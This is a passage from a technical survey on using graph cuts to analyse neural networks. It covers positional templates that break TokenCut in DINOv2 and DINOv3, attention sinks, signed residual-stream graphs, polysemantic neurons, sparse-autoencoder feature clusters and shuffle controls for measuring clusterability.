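| Template coordinates multiplied by | Same content, opposite template | Unrelated content, same template |
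|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

With the features unchanged, TokenCut would join the unrelated patches and separate the matching ones.

Lin and colleagues also ran TokenCut on 50 new noise images. It returned the same box every time with DINOv3-B and the same top-left box 46 times with DINOv2-B, while the boxes from DINO-B varied. On photographs from VOC07, the DINOv2 and DINOv3 models often missed the object in a similar way. In 34% to 58% of the photographs, depending on the model, they returned a wrong box that ran along two borders and covered at least 40% of the image.

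### Scaling the template down

The proposed correction multiplies each patch's coordinate along each template direction by a fixed number, chosen to reduce that direction's variance on noise to the median variance of the remaining directions. If a direction has 100 times the median variance, its coordinates are multiplied by 0.1. The numbers come from a single noise image and are the same for all photographs. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which TokenCut found an object.

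| Model | VOC07, raw | VOC07, scaled | COCO20K, raw | COCO20K, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | 68.7 | – | 59.0 | – |
| DINOv2-S | 40.7 | 63.4 | 36.4 | 54.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 47.7 | 65.4 | 40.4 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2-L | 46.4 | 65.5 | 38.8 | 57.2 |
| DINOv3-S | 39.6 | 65.4 | 29.0 | 54.2 |
| DINOv3-B | 42.5 | 68.1 | 27.0 | 58.7 |
| DINOv3-L | 39.9 | 63.2 | 27.2 | 54.5 |

With the correction, the newer models perform about as well as DINO, so their better features give little advantage in this task.

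Two experiments support a causal interpretation. In the first, Lin and colleagues multiplied the template coordinates by factors from 0 to 4. Scores rose steadily as the factor decreased from 1 and fell as it increased above 1. Most of the gain came between 1 and 0.5. This fits the calculation above, in which halving the coordinates cuts the template's share of the squared length from 65% to 32% and makes the matching pair the more similar one.

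They then added DINOv3-B's template to the keys of DINO-B. When the template held about the same share of the variance as in DINOv3-B, DINO-B's score dropped to DINOv3-B's level. Shuffling the template's values among the patches, which destroys the spatial pattern, lowered the score just as much. The drop therefore depends on how much variance the unrelated directions hold, not on their spatial pattern. The noise test finds unrelated directions only by their spatial pattern, so it would miss a dominant direction that has none.

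The score depends heavily on which directions are chosen. Scaling 13 random directions in DINOv3-B left the score at 42.6, while scaling directions from five other noise images gave 68.0 on average. Removing the same number of the strongest directions found in photographs raised DINOv3-B to 59.1 but lowered DINOv2-B to 30.1, presumably because those directions also carry content. Whitening, the remedy in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, gives all directions equal variance. It lowered both models' scores, to 40.8 and 36.4.

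The correction acts on uncentred keys, so it also shrinks any part of a shared offset that lies along the template directions. Some of the gain may come from that, but the researchers did not test centring alone. They also seem to have chosen a TokenCut threshold on VOC07, although the gains are about as large on the other two collections.

For DINOv3, an even simpler remedy may be to use the keys of a single attention head, because the template is concentrated in some of the last layer's heads. In DINOv3-B, the head with the smallest share of the template scored 71.5 on held-out VOC07 pictures, compared with 67.8 for all the heads after scaling. In DINOv2-B, no head is free of the template, and the best one scored only 46.2.

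The study is a recent preprint, and no one seems to have published a reply or independent replication. But other groups have found related patterns with different methods.

### Training objectives that preserve the template

DINO learns to produce matching summaries of different crops of the same image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level objective, in which the model predicts the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Lin and colleagues compared 24 models by the share of their response that stays the same from one noise image to the next. This share was 0.08 to 0.24 in the four models trained only at the image level and 0.48 to 0.96 in the other 20. Both groups averaged about 0.72 a third of the way through the layers, but only the image-level models lost most of that share by the end.

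Released models differ in more than their objective, so the researchers trained two small transformers on the same images in the same order, one with the patch-level objective and one without. The model trained with it scored 5.6 points lower at finding objects but was better at classifying images (69.7% against 66.3%). They also continued training iBOT, a released model, with and without its patch-level objective, and the copy that kept it ended 8.4 points lower at finding objects. These results are good evidence that the objective matters. The researchers' explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that predicting hidden patches trains a model to fill in missing content.

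Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, reached a similar conclusion from real photographs. They computed each model's principal components, the directions of greatest variance over a large image collection, and looked for components that behave alike on photographs and on synthetic noise. For each component, they recorded how often the coordinate at each patch position was positive on each kind of image. A position scores 0.95 if the coordinate is positive 95% of the time on both, and 0.10 if it is positive 95% of the time on photographs but 5% on noise.

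The method suppresses components that score above 0.75. This threshold is only slightly higher than 0.71, the score of a component that has no preference for any position and is positive half the time on both kinds of image. Still, all six models trained to predict hidden patches had at least two components above the threshold, while DINO and a model trained with labels had none. The top two components followed the left–right and top–bottom position of a patch.

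Together, suppressing these components and changing how TokenCut picks the foreground raised its score on ECSSD, a test of finding the most prominent object, from 71.3 to 80.6 for DINOv2 and from 72.5 to 85.2 for CAPI, another model trained on hidden patches. On another collection, DUT-OMRON, the percentage of correctly labelled pixels fell from 75.1 to 71.8 for DINOv2.

Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues improved DINOv3-B only from 37.0 to 42.6 on ECSSD, while Lin and colleagues raised it from 68.1 to 81.9. The choice of features probably explains part of this difference, because Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues cut a graph of the model's final outputs instead of its keys. When Lin and colleagues tried the outputs on VOC07, their correction raised DINOv3-B only from 47.5 to 57.8. The outputs of the largest DINOv3 model, with seven billion parameters, may not need correcting. *DINOv3* (2025) reports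 a TokenCut score of 66.1 for them on VOC07, compared with 61.1 for the outputs of a small DINO. So the failure depends on the size of the model and on which of its features go into the graph.

A strong template doesn't always ruin the cut. MAE, which predicts the pixels of hidden patches, had a recurring share of 0.67 on noise but scored 80.0 on ECSSD without any correction, close to DINO's 82.6. The recurring share describes the response to noise and may be a poor measure of how much variance the template accounts for on photographs.

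### Position in the features

Much of the template seems to record where a patch is. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) noticed that when they used DINOv3 to match patches between photographs, a patch on the left of one picture tended to match patches on the left of another, whatever they showed, especially in plain background areas. They pass one noise image through the model, find the strongest directions in its features, and remove them completely by projection. They do not subtract the mean first, so the projection probably also removes much of any shared offset.

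The correction raised the share of correct matches between points on similar objects in different pictures from 59.8% to 66.4% for DINOv3-B, but only from 66.8% to 67.1% for DINOv2. A separate group, Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub (2026), got a similar benefit in *DINO-KNN*, which labels each patch by its nearest neighbours in a few annotated pictures. With five such pictures, the correction raised the average overlap with the true regions from 48.1% to 50.2%.

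Cuttano and colleagues remove 500 of 1,024 directions, far more than the 13 of 768 that Lin and colleagues scale down in DINOv3-B. They also keep the original features for grouping patches within one picture, where they consider position helpful. This appears to contradict the TokenCut results, but the two methods group patches differently. Cuttano and colleagues merge similar patches into many small regions, which works better when nearby patches look alike. TokenCut splits the picture only once, so a smooth gradient from one side to the other can easily determine the boundary.

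*What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a linear formula can predict a patch's position from its features. On noise images, the R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.98 for a small DINOv3, 0.89 for DINOv2-B and 0.52 for DINO-B. It was about zero for several models trained with labels or captions.

Being able to predict position from features doesn't prove that a cut will follow position. DINO scores 0.52 on position prediction, yet TokenCut works well on it. A formula can predict position from a direction with very little variance, and such a direction hardly affects cosine similarity.

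Information about position must enter the features through the model's position encoding, since attention alone ignores the order of the patches. DINO and DINOv2 add a learned code for each position before the first layer. DINOv3 rotates the queries and keys in every layer by amounts that depend on position, so that attention depends on the distance between patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output the coordinates of each patch from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with learned codes and with rotation, but not with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between patches the farther apart they are.

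They then replaced the positional encodings of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with ALiBi and briefly retrained the models. Position became much harder to predict, and performance on standard segmentation tests stayed about the same, but the retrained models represent large objects less well. Zeroing the four DINOv2 feature values that most reflected position only lowered the R² on microscope images from 0.86 to 0.84.

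The encoding is only part of the cause. EVA02 also uses rotation but had an R² near zero, so training must determine how much positional information remains in the final features.

The problem is worst in uniform images, where the patches differ so little in content that even a weak positional signal can determine the cut. Pawlowsky and colleagues show microscope images of materials in which k-means on DINOv2 features divides the image by position, even though the material looks much the same throughout. *PANC* warns of a similar problem in the graphs of low-contrast images.

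### Artifact tokens and registers

Individual patches can also have misleading features. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some vision transformers reuse a few patches in uninformative background areas, such as sky or wall, for internal computation. The features of these patches, called artifacts, no longer describe the image content there and have unusually large norms (vector lengths). The large norms don't affect a graph like TokenCut's, because cosine similarity ignores length. But an artifact's direction may be closer to those of other artifacts than to those of neighbouring background features, so a cut could separate the artifacts as a small component.

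The remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, which the model can use for this purpose and the analyst then discards. Darcet and colleagues report that this removes the artifacts entirely and makes object discovery possible with larger models, but it requires training the model with registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead adds a register to an already trained model. This sharpened the intermediate maps of LOST, the other object-finding method described earlier, but did little to improve maps made from values, which already contain less background noise.

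Registers do not fix the template problem. In tests by Lin and colleagues, training DINOv2 with registers raised its VOC07 score from 40.7 to 43.3 for the small model, from 47.7 to 49.0 for the base model, and from 46.4 to 58.9 for the large model, so only the large model improved much. DINOv3, which has registers built in, still fails.

To find artifacts, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model and compares their similarities with those of the other tokens. This rule selects 2% of tokens even in a model without artifacts, so an analyst should also check whether their norms are clearly separated from the rest.

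Another proposed remedy is to choose better heads. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) builds TokenCut's graph from heads that respond to objects, taken from several layers, and reports gains on VOC07 of 9.5 points for DINOv2 and 4.8 for DINOv3. When Lin and colleagues tested the method on six models, the changes ranged from −5.0 to +6.0. They were comparing it with their own correction, so a test by a third group would be stronger evidence than either result.

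### Hubs

Features with many dimensions also tend to produce hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which presents a software package for measuring and reducing this effect, also describes antihubs, which are not among the nearest neighbours of any other point. Points near the average of the data are the most likely to be hubs, according to *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023). *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) notes that in data with several clusters, points near the centre of each cluster also tend to become hubs.

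Hubs matter most in nearest-neighbour graphs. Suppose a graph has two groups of 500 nodes, and each node is joined to the ten nodes on its neighbour list. If every list contains only nodes from the same group, and no two nodes are on each other's lists, separating the groups cuts no edges. If five hubs in the first group then replace half of the entries on every list in the second group, the same division cuts 2,500 edges and its n-cut rises from 0 to 0.53, although the groups have not changed.

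Centring reduces hubs because it removes the central position that makes some points close to everything. An alternative is to scale each similarity by how close a point's neighbours are, much like the adaptive bandwidths used against sparse outliers. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that scaling works better than centring for matching pictures with text, but this may not hold for graph cuts. A simpler option is to keep an edge only if each node is on the other's nearest-neighbour list. This limits a hub to ten edges in the example but leaves antihubs with none.

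### Checking a similarity graph

These checks take little time, and most of them need no labels:

1. Plot a histogram of the similarities before applying any threshold or power. If nearly all of them are high, suspect a shared offset. If the graph uses nearest neighbours, also count how many lists each node appears on, since a few very large counts indicate hubs.
2. Subtract the average feature, rebuild the graph and cut it again. If the components change substantially, the offset was affecting them. Any threshold has to be chosen again, because centring shifts all the similarities.
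3. Run the whole procedure on several noise images. The components should differ from one image to the next. If they are nearly the same each time, the model is supplying the boundary. In that case, measure the directions responsible, scale them down and repeat the cut on real inputs.
4. Build a second graph from the patches' positions alone, with heavier edges between closer patches, and compare its components with the real ones using the adjusted Rand index. Objects are compact, so some agreement is normal. Agreement is more suspicious if unrelated pictures also divide in the same places.

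## When neurons and attention weights do not form a suitable graph

Trained neural networks don't reliably have any of the properties that make graph cuts work well on road networks, even when the edge weights measure what the analyst wanted. In a road network, traffic between two towns is never negative, no town connects to nearly all the others, most roads join neighbouring towns, and each town lies in one region.

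### Edges with signs

Researchers usually avoid negative edges by taking absolute values or squares, but this removes the difference between positive and negative associations, as Hod and colleagues acknowledge. For example, among four neurons, the correlation might be 0.6 between a and b and between c and d, −0.8 between a and c and between b and d, and 0 for the other pairs. With absolute values, the lowest n-cut is 0.86 and groups a with c and b with d, so each component contains two neurons that respond in opposite ways. Grouping a with b and c with d gives a higher n-cut of 1.14.

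Dropping the negative edges would fix this example, but it can also lose information. *Applications of Structural Balance in Signed Social Networks* (2014) describes a network of friendly and hostile tribes. The friendly edges alone show two separate groups, while the hostile edges reveal three groups with no hostility inside any of them.

Signed methods keep both kinds of edge. *Semantic Word Clusters Using Signed Normalized Graph Cuts* (2016), which deals with synonyms and antonyms, defines a signed n-cut that adds this fraction for each component A:

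(cut(A) + 2 × neg(A)) / vol(A)

Here cut(A) and vol(A) use absolute weights, and neg(A) is the total absolute weight of the negative edges inside A, with each edge counted twice. Grouping a with c now gives (1.2 + 2 × 1.6)/2.8 for each component, or 3.14 in total, while grouping a with b still gives 1.14.

That 1.14 comes entirely from negative edges between the components, which are evidence for the division. *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs Applications to Graph Clustering* contrasts this with correlation clustering, which counts only positive edges between components and negative edges within them. The good division scores 0 by that measure, and the bad one scores 2.8.

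An analyst can solve the problem with a signed Laplacian, whose diagonal holds the sums of the absolute weights. In the example, its lowest eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives the right division. *On spectral partitioning of signed graphs* (2017) argues for keeping the ordinary Laplacian despite its negative eigenvalues, partly because minimising the signed ratio cut may lead to more cutting of positive edges. Both matrices give the same division here. The ordinary normalised cut cannot be used because every node has a negative degree, 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

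### Signed communities in the residual stream

The largest test of a signed method on language models uses the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer updates by addition. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) treated each position in this list as a node, or unit. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 4,096 units each, and recorded the units' values at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, at two points in every layer. At each point they correlated all pairs of units and kept each unit's 20 strongest correlations, with their signs.

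A signed version of Leiden and the Constant Potts Model (CPM) grouped the units. Two groups merge only if the positive weight between them exceeds the negative weight by more than 0.001 per pair of units, which comes to 10 for two groups of 100 units. This produced 6 to 87 nontrivial groups per layer.

Fernando and Guitchounts then compared four methods by asking whether units with connections to several groups affect a layer's output more than units connected mainly to one. They measured the effect with the layer's Jacobian, the table of rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. The table gives the number of layers, out of 32, with a significant positive result:

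| Method | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, a third trained | OLMo, trained | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMap, which needs non-negative weights | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Signed Leiden, resolution 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Signed Leiden, resolution 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Signed Leiden with CPM | 0 | 14 | 24 | 16 |

They conclude that all four methods show the same pattern, CPM most strongly. But the comparison does not show that keeping the signs helps. In Llama, InfoMap nearly matched the best signed method and far outperformed the other two, so the choice of objective seems to matter at least as much. Running CPM on the same graph with and without signs would isolate their effect. The pattern also differs in a third model, Gemma 4 E4B, where 13 of 42 layers had a significant negative result and only four had a positive one.

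In the untrained copy of OLMo, the groups accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes in all 32 layers, by a median of 19.2 standard deviations, a larger margin than in any trained model. A plausible reason is that before training, each layer passes its input on almost unchanged, so groups in adjacent layers line up regardless of the weights. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs report an untrained baseline where possible.

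Signed methods also assume that the signs are meaningful. In a model like Llama, reversing the sign of one residual-stream unit in every weight that writes to it or reads from it leaves the model's function unchanged but reverses the sign of all the unit's correlations with other units. If neuron *a* in the four-neuron example were a residual-stream unit, reversing it this way would change the best signed division to {*a*, *c*, *d*} and {*b*}. The absolute values of the correlations would stay the same. Signs are more meaningful for neurons with a ReLU, which can't output negative numbers.

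### Attention sinks as hubs

In a token graph, a single attention sink can hold much of the volume. In the table below, s is the first token of a text, b attends slightly to a, and d attends slightly to c:

| | s | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.86 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 |
| d | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

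Making the table symmetric and setting the diagonal to zero gives these degrees:

| Graph | s | a | b | c | d | Lowest n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With s | 1.68 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.14, isolating d |
| Without s | – | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33, separating a and b from c and d |

The sink token s holds 47% of the volume, and every other token connects mainly to it. Splitting off c and d together gives an n-cut of 1.22. Isolating a single token gives a lower value, so normalised cut does that instead. Deleting s reveals the two pairs, but the remaining edges have only 7% of the original weight, so small errors in the attention weights could change the division.

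The cause of attention sinks is not settled. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists several explanations and treats them as complementary. The simplest is that a head's attention proportions must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when the head has nothing to contribute. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) adds that a head can also switch off by having each token attend to itself. Once the diagonal is set to zero, such a head contributes only small residual weights to the graph.

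Other studies look for the mechanism behind attention sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises sharply at about layer 2, as does the norm of that token's representation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to a circuit, but finds that other models have sinks without one or another of the circuit's parts, so no single mechanism explains all sinks.

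Sinks don't always appear in the same place. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the four lowest layers of Pythia 1B had no sink at any training checkpoint examined. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and identified weaker sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, so deleting the first token does not always remove every sink. A safer rule is to add up the attention each token receives in a layer and divide by the number of tokens that could attend to it. In the example, this gives 0.87 for s and at most 0.10 for the others.

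Deleting the sink from the finished graph is better than deleting it from the model's input. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) removed sink tokens from the input of two language models that process graphs. New sinks appeared at many other positions in LLaGA, while sinks largely disappeared in TEA-GLM.

Two alternatives keep the sink. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) divides each attention weight by the square roots of its row and column totals. In the example, b's attention to s is eight times its attention to a, and the division reduces this ratio to 1.7. The lowest n-cut becomes 0.97 and separates c and d from the rest, so neither pair is split any longer, but s has to join one of them. *ASAP* (2026), a method for discarding uninformative image patches, uses the sink as a reference point and clusters tokens by how close they are to it in a random walk. This is better suited to separating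 useful tokens from useless ones than to grouping tokens by content.

### Connections that skip layers

The weight graphs described earlier connect only adjacent layers, which works if each layer receives its input only from the layer before it. In a transformer, every attention head and every block of neurons reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that any component can directly influence any later one because these outputs are added together.

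The smallest GPT-2 has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and only 1,584 of them are in adjacent layers. Adjacent layers account for 2/L of the pairs in a model with L equal layers, or a sixth for GPT-2 and a sixteenth for the 32 layers of Llama. A graph that links only adjacent layers can therefore leave out important links. *Talking Heads* (2024) found four heads in GPT-2 that communicate strongly with head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero). Three of them are in layer 6, so the graph would include only the link from the fourth, in layer 8. In Wang's graph of the same model, the median link spans five layers.

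Adjacent layers do not seem to have a special relationship either. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions in which each layer's output varies most with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.016 in Llama, the value expected by chance, and 0.032 in the trained OLMo.

Including every possible link creates the opposite problem, since 92% of pairs of heads in GPT-2 would have an edge. The model also stores no weight for most of these links, so the analyst has to calculate one, and the result is almost never exactly zero. For example, if an earlier neuron writes (1, 0, 2) to the residual stream and a later one reads it with weights (3, 1, −1), the connection weight is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1.

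These small weights add up because each neuron in Llama has about 444,000 possible partners in other layers. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, two unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.012, so unrelated neurons alone would give each neuron a degree of about 5,500. A hundred strong connections of 0.5 each would add only 50, or less than 1%, so they would have little influence on an n-cut.

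The usual remedy is to keep only exceptional links, as Wang does. The threshold then determines much of the graph's structure. The weights also still show only that one component can read another's output, not whether it does so on real text. Attribution graphs address this second problem, but only for the prompts the analyst chooses.

Image networks with skip connections pose a smaller version of the problem. When a unit feeds several layers, Hod and colleagues treat each of these inputs as a separate neuron. That keeps the connections, but a cut can then place copies of the same unit in different components. Fernando and Guitchounts avoid connections between layers by using the units of the residual stream as nodes. But they describe those units as bookkeeping channels, not separate computing elements, so grouping them does not group the parts of the network that compute.

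### Neurons with several functions

A partition puts each neuron in exactly one component, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

Suppose neurons a and b respond to faces, d and e respond to cars, and c responds to both. An edge of weight 1 joins any two neurons that share a feature. The n-cut is 0.75 whether c is grouped with the face neurons or the car neurons, so the graph provides no basis for choosing between them. Disabling a, b and c to test the face group would also damage car detection, while disabling only a and b would leave some face detection intact.

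The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores this hypothesis in small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a neuron with several meanings does not prove that superposition is the cause. The cause matters little for a graph cut, because c belongs in two groups either way.

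The most direct remedy is to let groups overlap. Replacing c with two copies, one connected to the face neurons and one to the car neurons, reduces the n-cut to 0. Clustering the edges instead of the nodes has a similar effect, since two of c's edges lead to face neurons and two to car neurons. But allowing more overlap always makes a low n-cut easier to reach, so the method needs a penalty for each extra membership. If most neurons help represent many features, the groups may overlap so heavily that studying them one at a time no longer simplifies the analysis.

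Published work on neurons often accepts the restriction of one module per neuron. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) assign every neuron in three Qwen2.5 models to one module, which is meant to represent the neuron's main function. They call this a simplification and suggest using a neuron's activations to find its other modules afterwards. They also note that earlier studies, which looked for the neurons behind each function on a list, found sets of neurons that overlapped considerably.

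Training a network to keep its clusters separate, known as modular training, does not solve the problem either. In image classifiers, Golechha and colleagues found clusters that could recognise a class such as ships almost unaided, both with and without modular training. In a Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised in either case.

### Cutting graphs of learned features

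Another option is to replace the neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders, a form of the dictionary learning described earlier, or by transcoders, which do something similar for the computation a block of neurons performs. Ideally, the face and car roles of neuron c become two separate nodes.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. They then used spectral clustering on these counts to divide the features into two groups, which separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. With three groups, the English features split mainly into those for short messages and dialogue and those for scientific papers.

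The researchers tried five ways of turning the counts into affinities, and the choice matters. Suppose that, in 1,000 blocks, two related features each appear in 100 and appear together in 50, while two unrelated features each appear in 10 and never together:

| Affinity | Related pair | Unrelated rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matching (share of blocks with both or neither) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard (blocks with both ÷ blocks with either) | 0.33 | 0 |
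| Phi coefficient (correlation of the two presences) | 0.44 | −0.01 |

Simple matching gives the unrelated pair the higher affinity because it counts joint absence. All five measures found the code and mathematics group, but the phi coefficient agreed best with the feature directions in the model's activation space. Phi can be negative, so using it brings back the problem of signed edges.

Li and colleagues report that this agreement exceeded chance by 954 standard deviations on one test and 74 on another. The groups are therefore related to the features' directions, but these results do not show that they have clear boundaries or separate functions. Two or three groups of thousands of features are also far too coarse to explain a particular behaviour.

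Finer groups may be too sparse for standard methods. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which specific features each co-occur with a general parent feature but rarely with one another, so the graph of a family looks like a star. With edge weights of 1 and γ = 0.1, the Constant Potts Model would stop adding features to a group once it had ten members, however large the family.

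Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found smaller groups and tested them by intervention. For each prompt, they took the most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and joined features in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed sets with no edges between them, so they needed no cut objective. Restricting edges to adjacent layers does less harm here because the features describe the residual stream, which carries information past the layers in between.

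Some groups corresponded to a country and others to a relation such as "capital city". Disabling the group for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria made the model answer questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. The table gives the average percentage of successful changes:

| Task | Change the subject | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 |
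| Country facts, single strongest feature | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Word translation | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb transformation | 48 | 23 | 19 |

The groups did better than single features, but changing many features at once is a stronger intervention, so a random group of equal size would have been a fairer comparison. Deng and colleagues also chose the groups by hand for each subject and relation, with rules that varied between tasks.

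Using features did not fully solve the problem of multiple meanings, since some groups for the word "beautiful" included features with descriptions about Scotland. The graph also omits features the model needs. The pruned features act as hubs because they are active in so many contexts, but disabling them made the model's output incoherent.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) directly compares transcoder features with neurons by sorting the nodes of attribution graphs into groups that share a concept. On 100 questions about state capitals, it placed 60.2% of features in groups but only 21.6% of neurons. For the capital of the state containing Burlington, the features included a group for Vermont and the neurons did not. This is good evidence that features are easier to label, but weaker evidence that neurons can't form useful groups, since Arora and colleagues obtained groups of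 neurons with clear effects on the same kind of question.

The nodes also depend on the autoencoder's size, since a larger one often splits one feature into several. The training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) can recover all the features only if they co-occur less than a critical amount, yet clustering by co-occurrence relies on features that appear together. An autoencoder may therefore be most likely to merge or distort the features that would form the tightest groups.

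## Testing whether the components are real and interpretable

Spectral clustering returns k components for any graph, even one with random edge weights, so an analyst has to test them. Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself shows whether it divides better than chance, and disabling components shows whether they have different functions. Repeating the analysis shows whether the components depend on an arbitrary choice.

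### Comparing the n-cut with shuffled weights

Some weights in a trained network are much larger than others, and a clustering algorithm can exploit this unevenness. The shuffle control introduced earlier keeps each layer's weights but shuffles their positions, so it measures how low the n-cut would be from the unevenness alone. In convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues shuffle the edge weights between channels, which is equivalent to changing which channels each kernel slice connects.

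The test compares each trained network with 50 shuffled copies of it, or 100 if the network is large. If r of the 50 copies have an n-cut at least as low as the trained network's, the p-value is (r + 1)/51. With 50 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.02, no matter how far the trained network's n-cut is below the others. The table gives some results for twelve components. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet and Inception are convolutional network designs. Each percentage is the n-cut divided by 12, which is the average share of a component's edge weight that leaves the component.

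| Network | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut (mean ± standard deviation) | Weight leaving, trained | Weight leaving, shuffled | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 70% | 77% | 23 |
| Digits, pruned, no dropout | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 74% | 77% | 10 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 ± 0.02 | 65% | 68% | 22 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 66% | 71% | 2 |
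| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 34.4% | 34.9% | 60 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 24.2% | 24.5% | 5 |

All five digit networks trained with dropout had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies. The difference is clearly not due to chance, but on average 70% of a component's edge weight still goes to other components. Randomly assigning neurons to twelve equal components would give about 92%. The shuffled copies also show about 15 points of the 22-point improvement over random assignment. Casper, Hod and colleagues call image networks "often highly clusterable" in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, which combines this test and the tests of function described below in one pipeline. The phrase reasonably describes some networks relative to their shuffled copies, but not how separate the components are.

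The number of standard deviations measures how certain a gap is, not how large it is. ResNet-50 has the most certain gap in the table, but that gap is only half a percentage point. ResNet-18's gap is ten times as large but only about two standard deviations wide. Chance effects tend to average out in a large network, so even a tiny gap can be highly significant.

Depth may explain much of ResNet-50's low n-cut. The network has about 50 layers, so most of its twelve components could be blocks of roughly four adjacent layers. Shuffling within layers would not change the n-cut of such a division, which would also explain why the shuffled copies differ so little from one another. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its modular architecture, which its shuffled copies share.

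The result also depends on how the network was trained. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout and pruning had an average n-cut of 6.34, compared with 7.98 for their shuffled copies. Without dropout, the average was 8.13, compared with 3.60 for the copies. After pruning, none of the 40 small convolutional networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. Networks trained with L1 regularisation also had far higher n-cuts than their copies, probably because of the nearly detached groups discussed earlier.

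### What the control should keep fixed

Pruning sets 90% of a digit network's weights to zero. An ordinary shuffle moves these zeros as well as the other weights, so it can't show whether the structure comes from which neurons are connected or from how strong the connections are. A topology-preserving shuffle permutes only the non-zero weights, so the same neurons stay connected. If a neuron's incoming weights are 5, 0, 0 and 2, the first and last may change, but the two zeros stay in place.

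In the examples that Filan and colleagues plot, the topology-preserving copies have lower n-cuts than the ordinary shuffled copies, and the trained networks have the lowest. So both the pattern of connections and their strengths help lower the trained networks' n-cuts. With dropout, the pattern alone accounts for a large part of the gap between trained and ordinary shuffled networks.

Neither shuffle preserves each neuron's total weight, so the comparison mixes the effect of a few heavily connected neurons with the effect of grouping. A stricter control would shuffle the weights within each layer while keeping each neuron's total weight roughly the same.

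Filan and colleagues also changed the training data. They used images of random pixels with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The table shows pruned networks trained without dropout:

| Training data | Training accuracy | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| 60,000 random images | 10% | 9.34 | 9.33 |
| 3,000 random images | 100% | 8.75 | 9.15 |

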